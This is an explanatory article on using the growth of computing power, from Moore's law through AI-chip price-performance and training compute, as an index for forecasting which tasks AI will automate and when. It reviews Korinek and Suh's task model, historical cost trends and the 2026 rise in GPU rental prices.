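# Growth in computing power as an index of automation: Moore's law in forecasts of AI capability

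## What does it mean to use compute as an index of automation?

Compute is the amount of calculation that computers can apply to a task. Some economists and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use its growth as an index of automation, a single rising number that indicates the most complex task machines can do at a given date. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades and is well documented, while machine intelligence has no agreed unit. Anyone who accepts the index can extrapolate the growth in computing power to predict what machines will be able to do, and when.

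*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) presents one of the simplest versions of the idea. (Korinek and Suh use AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can perform every task humans can.) It orders all the tasks that make up human work by how much compute a machine needs for each. Adding up numbers in a spreadsheet comes near the beginning, and walking on two legs over uneven ground comes much later. The automation index marks the most compute-intensive task that machines can perform today. Korinek and Suh assume the index grows exponentially, so machines can perform more tasks each year. The number added in a given year depends on how many tasks fall within the range of compute that the index passes through.

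Tasks are ranked by how hard they are for machines, which can differ greatly from how hard they are for people. A basic computer can do a single sum in one operation, while a human brain, by Korinek and Suh's rough estimate, probably uses the equivalent of billions. Seeing, by contrast, feels effortless to people but takes a great deal of computation.

### Units

The usual unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers in the format that computers use for very large and very small values. The legal definition in the EU's AI Act, given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers "any mathematical operation or assignment" with such numbers. FLOP measure an amount of computation, while FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measure its speed. Writers often confuse the two. Even *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy from the research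 organisation Epoch AI, defines FLOP in a footnote as operations per second but uses it elsewhere for totals.

According to *GATE*, Nvidia's H100, then the leading chip for training AI, cost about $30,000 and could do around 10^15 FLOP/s, or roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Even at its full rated speed, a single H100 would need more than 3,000 years to do that much computation.

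Developers use training compute to build a model by adjusting its internal numbers against large amounts of data. Anyone who runs the finished model uses inference compute. Training is a fixed cost, because people can copy a trained model without training it again, whereas every use requires more inference compute. Developers can partly substitute one kind of compute for the other. A smaller model that generates many answers and keeps the best can match a larger model that answers once, though *GATE* puts the limit of this substitution at a few powers of ten.

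It is not always clear whether an automation index is supposed to track training compute or inference compute. Korinek and Suh define the complexity of a task by the compute a machine needs to execute it, which is inference compute. Yet one of the two trends they offer as a pattern for the index's growth is the rise in training compute, and their definitions don't imply that training and inference compute grow at the same rate.

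Price-performance is the amount of computing that a dollar buys, after inflation. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts it as FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price for graphics processing units (GPUs) such as the H100. The chart uses theoretical peak speed at one standard level of numerical precision, and Our World in Data warns that it leaves out the cost of electricity, cooling and buildings. A more expensive chip can still provide more computing per dollar. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost at its launch in 2016, but Epoch AI put its performance at roughly 200 times the P100's, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing.

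### Growth rates, doubling times and straight lines

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, the tiny switches that do its work, doubles about every two years. Suppose some quantity follows that rule exactly. Two years of growth must multiply it by 2, so one year multiplies it by the square root of 2, about 1.41, which is growth of 41% a year. Ten years hold five doublings, and five doublings multiply it by 32. For any doubling time *D*, a quantity that starts at *N*₀ reaches after *t* years

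$$N(t) = N_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}$$

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\log N(t) = \log N_0 + \frac{\log 2}{D}\,t$$

This is the equation of a straight line in *t*. Steady exponential growth therefore looks straight on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each multiplication by ten takes up the same space. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, used such an axis for his original 1965 graph, which had only a handful of points.

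Real transistor counts also give the doubling time. The average microprocessor had 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, according to Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts*. The count grew by a factor of about 25 million, or 24.6 doublings in 50 years, which is one doubling every 2.03 years.

A small change in the doubling time makes a large difference over decades. In her well-known 2020 forecast of when AI might transform the economy, Ajeya Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years. That gives a 256-fold gain over twenty years, while a doubling time of two years gives a 1,024-fold gain.

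A straight line on a logarithmic chart describes only what has happened so far. Moore's law is an observed trend, not a law of nature, as Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) points out. Strictly, it covers only transistor counts, though Korinek and Suh, like many people, use the name more loosely for chip performance. The difference matters because, as the forecasting forum post *Transformative AI and Compute* explains, extra transistors help engineers build faster chips but don't guarantee speed, and the speed of ordinary processors fell behind the transistor count after about 2005.

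### Work as a set of tasks

An index of automation has to track progress through a list of tasks. Economists have a well-developed framework for this, in which output comes from many separate tasks, and either labour or machines can do a task once someone has invented the machine for it. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, modelled inventions that save labour but need more capital, and found that only countries with high productivity adopt them. A machine can therefore exist but go unused because workers are cheaper. In 2018, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo stressed that technology creates new tasks for people as well as taking old ones away. Korinek and Suh draw on this work, as does Restrepo's later model. *Tasks at Work* (2026) sets out the framework with both effects.

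New tasks are a problem for the index because they could keep extending the scale it moves along. Korinek and Suh get round this by dividing work into much smaller units. "Teach theories of economics" is a single entry in O\*NET, a database of occupations and their tasks. They split it into recalling theories, preparing slides, decoding students' questions, reading their faces and many other steps. At that level, they argue, a novel job such as writing prompts for AI systems only recombines things people could always do. They may be right, but the index then runs over units far smaller than O\*NET's entries, so a forecaster can't use the database to look up how many FLOP each one requires.

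Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, puts compute into the task framework with one equation:

$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

Here *X* is the amount of some kind of work done, *L* and *Q* are the human labour and compute that go into it, and *α* is the compute needed to replicate one unit of human work. If *α* is 1,000, 5,000 units of compute do the work of five people. If *α* is infinite, compute can do none of the work. A task can become feasible to automate because *Q* grows or because better algorithms lower *α*, but an index of raw compute measures only the growth in *Q*. To account for this, many forecasters use *effective compute*, which multiplies the number of physical operations by how much more efficient algorithms have become since a reference date.

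### Why a forecaster wants an exogenous driver

A variable is exogenous if its value comes from outside the model and endogenous if the model determines it. In a simple model of the wheat market, the weather is exogenous and the price of bread is endogenous. Compute is exogenous in Korinek and Suh's model and in Restrepo's. It grows at a given pace regardless of what happens to wages, profits or AI research.

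Compute appeals to forecasters because they have little evidence for estimating directly when machines will be able to do, say, an accountant's job. They can instead ask how much compute the job would take and when somebody will be able to afford that much. The second question is about hardware and budgets, for which there are decades of figures. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes Cotra's forecast in these terms, and argues that compute is potentially easier to measure than the other main ingredients of AI progress, data and algorithms.

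This is a real gain, but it leaves the harder question of how much compute it takes to do an accountant's job, which is still a question about AI and is poorly understood. Even the easier question of affordability depends on three factors that multiply together: the price of a FLOP, the amount developers are willing to spend, and algorithmic progress. Only the price is a hardware trend, and Cotra thought her hardware forecast was probably the least informed part of her model.

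Treating growth in compute as exogenous is harmless enough as a modelling choice, but claiming that it really is exogenous is much stronger. Restrepo says openly that he assumes it, and his results need only that compute eventually becomes large enough, by whatever path. *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), a blog post with a chart of computation per dollar, makes the stronger claim that humanity's capacity to compute has compounded "exogenous to the economy" for as long as anyone can measure it. A long straight line is weak evidence for that, because chip factories have to be paid for and steady spending on research could produce the same line. *GATE* makes compute endogenous. In that model, investment buys effective compute, which automates tasks and so raises output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published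 comment on Restrepo's paper, argue that the exogenous assumption hides some of the most important economics of the transition, and they urge modellers to drop it.

### Four links

To get from a chart of hardware to a claim about jobs, the forecaster needs all of the following:

1. Hardware gets cheaper, so that a dollar buys more operations each year.
2. Developers and users put more compute into AI.
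3. More compute makes AI systems more capable.
4. More capable systems take over tasks that people used to do.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. Chips could stop getting cheaper, and Thompson and colleagues think progress there is already harder to sustain as the parts of a chip approach the size of atoms. AI could still use more compute for a while, because budgets can grow and have been growing. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023. Extrapolating the fivefold figure therefore assumes large increases in spending as well as better hardware. Chips could also keep getting cheaper while the extra ones go into phones or Bitcoin mining rather than AI.

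Even if AI gets the compute, its capability may lag behind the index, because the returns to extra compute diminish with scale and some kinds of problem respond to it much less than others. Capability may also grow faster than the index, because a better algorithm can do the same job with fewer operations.

People may keep their jobs even when a system could do them. Restrepo separates work that compute could do from work that would be economical to automate. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study which estimated that, for tasks computer vision could already handle, human labour would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Korinek and Suh add that a society may choose to keep human judges and priests.

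Evidence for one link therefore does little to support the others. Fifty years of steady growth in transistor counts is evidence about the price of hardware, but not about whether a law firm will replace its clerks. A forecaster who gives each of the four links a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 66%.

### Dating events and putting them in order

Using the index to predict the order in which machines will master tasks requires much less information than using it to predict when they will. If one task needs a hundred times the compute of another, the index implies that machines will master the less demanding task first. That prediction holds whether compute doubles every year or stalls for two decades, and it requires knowing only the ratio between the two tasks' compute needs, not the amounts. It can still be wrong, because tasks differ in ways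 that a single number can't capture. For example, a new algorithm may cut the compute needed for the more demanding task a thousandfold without helping with the other, which would reverse the order.

To predict the year a task will be automated, a forecaster needs to know the actual amount of compute the task requires, how much is available now, how fast compute is growing, and how long firms take to adopt a working machine. A task that needs 1,000 times today's compute is about ten doublings away, or twenty years if compute doubles every two years. If the estimate of the compute needed is off by a factor of ten, which would be a modest error in this field, the date moves 6.6 years earlier or later. The choice of trend can matter even more. Korinek and Suh note that the compute in leading AI systems had been doubling roughly every six months, and at that pace the same task is five years away.

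Forecasters have still used the index to set dates. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, tied the arrival of capable machines to thresholds of raw computing power. Restrepo gives no dates because he describes where the economy ends up. Korinek and Suh's two AGI scenarios reach full automation after 20 years and 5 years, but they took these dates from a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023, not from any measurement of compute. They then set the complexity of the hardest human task so that the index would reach it in those years.

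## How fast has computing power grown?

To forecast dates with an automation index, one has to choose a growth rate for computing power, and there are many historical rates to choose from. Depending on the measure, computing power has recently doubled every five months, doubled every two years, or hardly grown. The measures include transistors on a chip, work per unit of electricity, operations per dollar and the size of the largest AI training run, and people call several of them Moore's law.

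### Transistors, speed and electricity

Moore made his original claim in 1965 in the magazine *Electronics*, when he directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor. Putting more components on a chip spreads its fixed costs, but putting on too many makes more chips defective, so at any given time there is a number at which each component costs least. Moore observed that this number had been doubling every year and expected this to continue for at least ten years, bringing it to about 65,000 by 1975. He later called this "a wild extrapolation". In 1975 he forecast that yearly doubling would last until about 1980 and then slow to a doubling every two years, which would reduce the gain over a decade from 1,024-fold to 32-fold.

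The other doubling time often attributed to Moore, 18 months, comes from David House, an Intel executive. House reasoned in 1975 that chip performance would double that fast because transistors would get faster as well as more numerous. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) mistakenly credits Moore with the 18-month forecast.

House was relying on a regularity that Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues had described in 1974, now known as Dennard scaling. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former length. Its area falls to about half, so twice as many fit on a chip. Its capacitance, which is the charge it takes up per volt, falls to 0.7, and the engineers can lower the voltage to 0.7 as well. The smaller transistor also switches about 1.4 times as fast. Switching power is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared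 times frequency, so the new transistor's power, as a share of the old one's, is

$$0.7 \times 0.7^2 \times 1.4 \approx 0.48$$

With each new generation, a transistor used about half the power and took up half the area, so power and heat per square millimetre stayed constant. A chip of the same size could therefore hold twice as many transistors, running 40% faster, for the same electricity.

This broke down between about 2005 and 2007. The voltage at which a transistor switches on does not shrink with its size, so engineers could no longer keep lowering the supply voltage, and very small transistors leak current even when off. As a result, raising clock speeds made chips hotter. Intel had already cancelled two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004 for this reason, and clock speeds have risen little since. Manufacturers put several processing cores on each chip instead. Extra cores speed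 up work that splits into independent pieces but do little for a job whose steps must run in order. Transistor counts kept rising at close to the old rate, although chip architects report some slowing since about 2010.

Growth in energy efficiency also slowed. Jonathan Koomey found in 2010 that the number of computations per joule had doubled every 1.57 years for about half a century, starting with vacuum-tube computers. In 2016, he and Samuel Naffziger found that the doubling time after 2000 was about 2.6 years. Efficiency improves about 83-fold in a decade at the older rate and 14-fold at the newer one. A data centre with a fixed supply of power can increase its output only as fast as its chips become more efficient.

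### The cost of a calculation

None of these series measures price, which matters to a firm deciding whether to replace a clerk. Nordhaus compiled the longest price record, covering 253 computing devices for which he could find at least rough data on price and performance, from hand calculation to the personal computers of 2006. He estimated how much a standard amount of arithmetic cost on each. His unit of computing power is the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. The abacus rates only slightly above one on this scale. An abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in a 1946 contest in Tokyo, and Nordhaus puts the champion's speed at about four and a half times that of pen and paper. But the lowest Japanese licence for abacus users required a speed only about 10% above hand calculation.

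By 2006, computing had improved on hand calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure. Speed had risen about 2 trillion-fold, while cost had fallen about 7 trillion-fold after inflation and about 73 trillion-fold relative to wages. The wage comparison is closest to what an index of automation is meant to measure, because it compares the cost of a machine doing a sum with the cost of a person doing it.

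Nearly all of this growth came after the Second World War. The best machines before the war calculated 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and Nordhaus's estimate of the yearly fall in the cost of computing before 1945, 0.6%, is statistically indistinguishable from zero. His test for a change in the trend puts the break at 1944, though it can't rule out the years on either side. These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim in *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* that computing capacity has compounded for as long as anyone can measure it.

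The growth after the break was fast but uneven. The cost of computation halved about every 1.9 years between 1945 and 1980, and about every 1.1 years from then until 2006. The pace varied more between individual decades, with halving taking 3.2 years in the decade after 1975 and about 11 months in the decade after 1985. A forecaster in 1985 who extrapolated the previous ten years would have expected computing to become about nine times cheaper by 1995, but on Nordhaus's fitted trend it became nearly 1,700 times cheaper. Nordhaus could not explain the slow decade after 1975.

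The work computers do has changed, so Nordhaus had to chain different tests together to compare adding machines with Dell computers. The early figures are based on addition, and the later ones on suites of programs that include chess and quantum physics. To check whether the chained index had drifted, he had a modern computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person by this direct test and 410 billion times as fast by the chained index, which is reassuringly close. Tests agree less closely over shorter periods. For 30 personal computers tested in 1998 and 1999, performance per dollar improved by 24% a year on one suite of office programs and 38% on another.

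The price of computing can also fall much faster than the price of computers. Nordhaus's figures for the 1990s imply that the price of computing halved about every 1.2 years, while the US government's price index for personal computers and workstations implies that their prices halved about every 2.2 years. This is partly because computer buyers pay for much besides calculation. In late 2005, an $809 Dell computer contained a $218 processor, and drives, ports and cases get cheaper much more slowly than processors.

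### Evidence of a slowdown

Forecasts of AI usually assume that hardware will keep getting cheaper at the usual rate. Grace (2017) checked this assumption for AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting. For a couple of decades, computing had become ten times cheaper about every four years, so price-performance doubled every 1.2 years. In the two best sources she could find, one for the theoretical speed of GPUs and one for measured performance, a tenfold gain now took about twelve years, or 3.6 years per doubling. Grace acknowledged problems with the data. Figures for prices and speeds conflicted everywhere, and an error too small to notice on a chart covering fifteen powers of ten can be as large as several years of recent progress.

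AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), which its editors later extended with data up to 2017, estimates that a tenfold gain has recently taken 10 to 16 years. Among the older studies it compares, one team found a tenfold gain every 5.6 years when it counted instructions per second, and every 7.7 years when it counted floating-point operations on the same set of processors. Agreement among the long-run studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because Nordhaus and at least one other team used data that Hans Moravec had gathered.

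*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) provides the most thorough evidence of a slowdown, extending Nordhaus's work to 2022. For ordinary processors (CPUs), it combines scores on industry-standard tests with launch prices to calculate the cost of computation. Averaged over four tests, this cost halved about every 1.5 years from 2000 to 2005, every 3.4 years from 2005 to 2015, and every 21 years from 2015 to 2022.

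Doubling times are safer to compare across this literature than percentage growth rates, which different papers calculate differently. A quantity that doubles every year grows by 100% a year in ordinary terms, by 69% in natural logarithms, which Nordhaus uses, and by 30% in base-10 logarithms, which Coyle and Hampton use. Their figure of 1.4% a year for CPUs since 2015 is therefore about 3.3% in ordinary terms.

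The 21-year figure is also less reliable than it looks. On one of the four tests, which times a single floating-point job, the cost of computation rose after 2015, and this makes the average decline slower. On the test of how many whole-number jobs a system completes in a given time, cost still halved every 5.9 years. Chip shortages after 2020 may have worsened the slowdown, but it began before them. Even so, progress did slow relative to Moore's law. Nordhaus found that computers improved faster than the law implied from 1982 to 2001, whereas in Coyle and Hampton's data CPU performance lags behind it throughout.

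GPUs' cost per operation fell faster than CPUs', halving about every 2.1 years between 2006 and 2015 and every 3.7 years from 2015 to 2022, close to Grace's estimate. How fast the overall cost of computing fell depends on how much work had moved from CPUs to GPUs. Coyle and Hampton had no figures for that, so they tried different assumptions. If GPUs' share of the work started at 1% in 2006 and grew by 10% a year, the combined cost halved every 16 years after 2015, compared with every 3.6 years if the share grew by 30% a year.

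The slowdown is tied to a dispute about whether transistors are still getting cheaper. Chipmakers produce chips in batches on silicon discs called wafers, so the cost of a transistor is the cost of a finished wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. If a new process doubles the number of transistors and raises the cost of the wafer by half, each transistor costs 25% less. If the cost of the wafer also doubles, each transistor costs the same as before. The number of transistors on a chip could then keep doubling, in keeping with the popular version of Moore's law, without the economic benefit that Moore had in mind in 1965.

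Development, manufacturing and testing have become more expensive with each generation of chips, and the cost of chipmaking tools doubles about every four years. In September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, considered Moore's law dead, while Pat Gelsinger, then chief executive of Intel, disagreed. Both had a commercial interest in the question, since Nvidia designs its chips but pays other companies to make them, and Intel was trying to win back its lead in manufacturing. Chipmakers generally keep wafer prices confidential, so outsiders have to estimate them, and the question remains unsettled.

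### Why AI chips kept improving

Running or training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, called matrices, and most of those multiplications can be done at the same time. A CPU uses much of its area to run unpredictable sequences of instructions quickly. A GPU, originally designed to draw video images, fills that area with simple arithmetic units that work in parallel. As Coyle and Hampton recount, developers began to use GPUs for machine learning around 2010, and Google then designed its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) specifically for the matrix arithmetic that machine learning needs. Specialised chips like these do more useful work with each transistor, so they could keep improving when transistors were improving more slowly.

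Using shorter numbers has also made computing faster. Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, traditionally 32 or more for scientific work. Neural networks tolerate a good deal of rounding, so developers have moved to 16 bits, then 8, and in some cases 4. Shorter numbers take up less memory and need much smaller circuits, just as multiplying two four-digit numbers by hand takes 16 single-digit products, compared with 64 for two eight-digit numbers. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's rated speed. Our World in Data warns that its chart of GPU price-performance, which uses 32-bit speeds, may therefore understate what AI developers get. This source of growth is limited, because going from 32 bits to 4 takes only three halvings, which together increase rated speed by a factor of about eight.

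Epoch AI's newest estimate accounts for precision by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score, so any gain from using shorter numbers is additional to the measured growth. This measure gives the 49% yearly growth mentioned earlier, for the period from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. The doubling time is 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3.

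Growth over those three years looks uneven. Price-performance grew at only 6% a year until the middle of 2024. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. A trend fitted to twelve quarters with one big change of generation is weak evidence about the next ten years. A longer comparison gives the trend some support, though it uses only two chips. The 37-fold gain between the P100 of 2016 and the GB300 of 2025 also works out to a doubling about every 1.7 years.

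Coyle and Hampton's figure of 3.7 years for GPUs between 2015 and 2022 is based on 32-bit speeds. Chip designers have put much of their effort into units that handle shorter numbers, so the choice of 32-bit speeds probably accounts for part of the gap. It may not account for all of it, since Coyle and Hampton took the trend to be similar across number formats. Some of the difference could be a real acceleration.

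Price-performance also depends on what sellers charge. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and Nvidia's GB300 delivered 2.3 times as much. But Epoch prices Google's chip at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's large margin. If that margin shrank or grew, the price of compute would change without any change in engineering.

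### Higher prices in 2026

Epoch's price series stops at the end of 2025. In 2026 renting AI chips became more expensive. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. It attributed the rise to a surge in demand for AI models and to newly funded AI companies looking for chips. A dollar therefore rented about 28% less computing on the same hardware in March than in October.

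Short-term rental prices for newer chips rose even faster. On an index followed by Tom Tunguz, a venture investor, the price of a B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. Prices kept rising into the autumn. According to IntuitionLabs, which tracks providers' price lists on its blog, Amazon's rate for H100s booked in advance rose from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October, and the rate at Runpod, a smaller provider, from $3.29 to $3.99.

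The broadest survey, *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026), followed 17 chip models across 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median hourly price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest group of chips and from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips from 2020 to 2023, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for the oldest group. The increase for the newest group exaggerates the change because the mix of chips on offer shifted. The group includes the B300, for example, which was not yet on sale in 2024.

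The evidence on purchase prices is weaker. Epoch puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) found listings from $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, a range too wide to show whether the price rose, fell or stayed the same. Akash Network, which like Spheron rents out computing power, cites two press reports that Nvidia systems shipping in early 2027 will cost 15% to 17% more. If they are right, the increase would still be small compared with the usual progress. A 15% price rise would cut one year's 49% gain in price-performance to about 30%.

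So the fall in price that the index assumes stopped in 2026, at least for anyone renting chips. Rent is the price that matters to a firm choosing between a machine and an employee, so a forecast of another 49% fall would have been badly wrong for that firm. Rents stopped falling because customers were bidding against one another for a limited, though still fast-growing, supply of chips, not because the chips had become worse.

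### Training runs and the world's stock of compute

The compute used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a range of four- to sixfold a year, and its *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the total increase since 2020 at about 10,000-fold. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The supply of AI chips has grown more slowly. The combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it was growing about sixfold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since then, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

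According to an earlier estimate, total installed computing power had been growing about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, faster than new sales have grown lately. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, recent sales will soon make up most of the total, and the total will end up growing at the same rate.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported the world's total AI computing power in January 2026. One H100 equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, so 15 million could in principle do about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s. At that speed, they could have repeated Grok 4's training run in a little over nine hours. Even the largest training runs have therefore used only a small part of the world's AI compute.

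That leaves developers room to increase their share, and they have been doing so. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest is now SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.5 million H100 equivalents. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been expanding their compute faster than the world as a whole, according to Epoch AI, though they can do so only until they hold most of the world's compute.

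### How much of the growth is hardware?

A developer can put more compute into a training run by buying chips that do more per dollar, spending more on chips, or running them for longer. Only the first of these resembles Moore's law.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, estimates that compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year and investment in hardware about 2.5-fold, which together multiply compute by about 3.75 each year. Better algorithms make *effective* compute grow even faster. The 1.5-fold rate is meant to hold for six decades, which is reasonable as an average but obscures how much the rate varied, as Nordhaus found.

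How much of the 3.75 should one credit to hardware? Because the two factors multiply, comparing 1.5 with 2.5 directly gives the wrong answer. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. With base-2 logarithms the results are also easy to read, since they count doublings per year:

$$\log_2 1.5 + \log_2 2.5 = 0.585 + 1.322 = 1.907$$

Hardware supplies 0.585 of the 1.907 doublings a year:

$$\frac{0.585}{1.907} \approx 31\%$$

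Rising spending accounts for the other 69%. If spending stopped growing, compute would still grow, but its doubling time would lengthen from about 6 months to more than 20.

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, arrives at a similar split between better chips and higher spending. Training compute had been doubling every six months, or increasing 16-fold every two years. Under Moore's law, in the loose sense of chip efficiency, chips become twice as efficient in that time, so spending has to rise eightfold. Better chips therefore account for one of the four doublings, or 25%.

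Neither calculation separates out the length of training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, runs have been getting longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Combining this with Epoch's fivefold growth in training compute and its 49% growth in price-performance leaves a factor of about 2.4 to explain:

$$5 \approx 1.49 \times 1.4 \times 2.4$$

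In terms of doublings, better value for money accounts for about 25% of the growth, longer runs for about 21% and the remaining factor for about 54%. Most of that remainder must be extra spending on chips, though it also includes the move to shorter numbers and any change in how fully developers use their hardware. The split is rough, because the three estimates cover different years and different sets of models. It fits with Epoch's separate finding that the cost of training has risen about 3.5-fold a year. Longer runs cost more because they use the same chips for more time, and multiplying the growth in run length (1.4) by the remaining factor (2.4) gives about 3.4.

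In all three splits, hardware accounts for between a quarter and a third of the growth in training compute. Calling this growth a new Moore's law is misleading, because most of it has come from rising budgets, which companies can freeze at short notice.

### What the choice of series does to a forecast

The table gives the doubling time of each main series, or the halving time for series that measure cost. The last column shows how long each would take to grow 1,000-fold if it continued at the same rate.

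| Series | Period | Doubling time | Years to grow 1,000-fold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip, first forecast | 1965–1975 | 1 year | 10 | Moore |
| Components per chip, revised forecast | from about 1980 | 2 years | 20 | Moore |
| Computations per joule | 1950s–2000 | 1.57 years | 16 | Koomey |
| Computations per joule | after 2000 | 2.6 years | 26 | Koomey and Naffziger |
| Cost of computation | 1945–1980 | 1.9 years | 19 | Nordhaus |
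| Cost of computation | 1980–2006 | 1.1 years | 11 | Nordhaus |
| Operations per dollar, cheapest hardware | 2011–2017 | 3.0–4.8 years | 30–48 | AI Impacts |
| Cost of computation, CPUs | 2015–2022 | 21 years | over 200 | Coyle and Hampton |
| Cost of computation, GPUs | 2015–2022 | 3.7 years | 37 | Coyle and Hampton |
| AI-chip performance per dollar | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 17 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | 9 months | 7.5 | Epoch AI |
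| Training compute of leading language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 4.3 | Epoch AI |

Leading AI models aren't trained on CPUs, so the figure of over 200 years is irrelevant to AI, and the period covered by Moore's 1965 forecast ended half a century ago. Several reasonable choices remain, but they can give dates more than a decade apart. If machines will master a task once they have 1,000 times today's compute, extrapolating training compute from 2026 gives a date of about 2030, while extrapolating the price-performance of AI chips gives about 2043. The uncertainty in Epoch's price-performance estimate, a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years, is enough to spread the second date from 2040 to 2049.

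The right series to use depends on what is keeping the task from being automated. If a system can already do the work but costs too much to run, the forecaster needs price-performance, and in 2026 needed to account for rising rental prices. If nobody has yet trained a system that can do it, training compute is the better guide for as long as budgets keep growing. A forecast can also combine the two. If training compute grows fivefold a year for three more years, and then only as fast as chips improve, the 1,000-fold gain takes about eight years and arrives in 2034.

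## How does a growing index become a share of tasks automated?

To predict what share of all work machines can do, a forecaster needs to know how much compute each task requires, or at least have a curve showing what share of tasks can be automated with a given amount of compute. Nobody has measured such a curve, so every model that links compute to automation has to assume one. The curve's shape often affects the result more than the growth rate of compute does.

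### Korinek and Suh's model

Korinek and Suh give each task a complexity *i*, which they prefer to read as the number of FLOP a machine needs to carry it out. Their task distribution Φ(*i*) is the share of all tasks with a complexity of *i* or less, so it climbs from 0 towards 1 as *i* increases. The automation index starts at *I*₀ and grows exponentially:

$$I(t) = I_0 e^{gt}$$

The growth rate *g* is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the doubling time, or 0.347 for a doubling every two years and 1.386 for a doubling every six months. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below the index, so the share of tasks that machines can do at time *t* is Φ(*I*(*t*)).

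If the index stands at a million operations and 60% of tasks need that many or fewer, machines can do 60% of tasks. When the index reaches two million, they may be able to do 61% or 95%, depending on how many tasks need between one and two million operations. Automation can therefore speed up, slow down or stop while the index grows exponentially, so predicting anything about jobs from that growth requires an assumption about how many operations different tasks need.

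For the scenario they call business as usual, Korinek and Suh assume a Pareto distribution, a curve that economists often use for top incomes. However high the index climbs, some tasks are harder still, but they become rarer:

$$1 - \Phi(i) = i^{-\lambda}$$

The number *λ* (lambda) sets how quickly they thin out. A small *λ* means a thick tail, with many tasks at very high levels of complexity. Putting the index in place of *i* gives the share of tasks that machines cannot yet do:

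$$1 - \Phi(I(t)) = \left(I_0 e^{gt}\right)^{-\lambda} = I_0^{-\lambda}\, e^{-\lambda g t}$$

The first factor on the right, *I*₀ to the power −*λ*, is the share of tasks that are unautomated today. From there, the unautomated share shrinks at a constant rate of *λg* a year and never reaches zero. Because the same fraction of a smaller remainder is automated each year, the number of newly automated tasks falls over time, even though the index grows exponentially.

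Korinek and Suh set *λg* at 0.01 and start with 60.8% of tasks automated, so the remaining 39.2% shrinks by about 1% a year. They chose the 60.8%, together with the initial stock of capital, to reproduce an economy in which workers receive 66% of income. The 1% rate gives output growth of about 2% a year, close to what advanced countries have experienced over the past century. Neither number comes from counting tasks or operations. At 1% a year, automating the first 60.8% of tasks would take 94 years, which would put the start of automation around 1930, before electronic computers existed. In this scenario the index has to represent all kinds of mechanisation, and its link to FLOP is loose.

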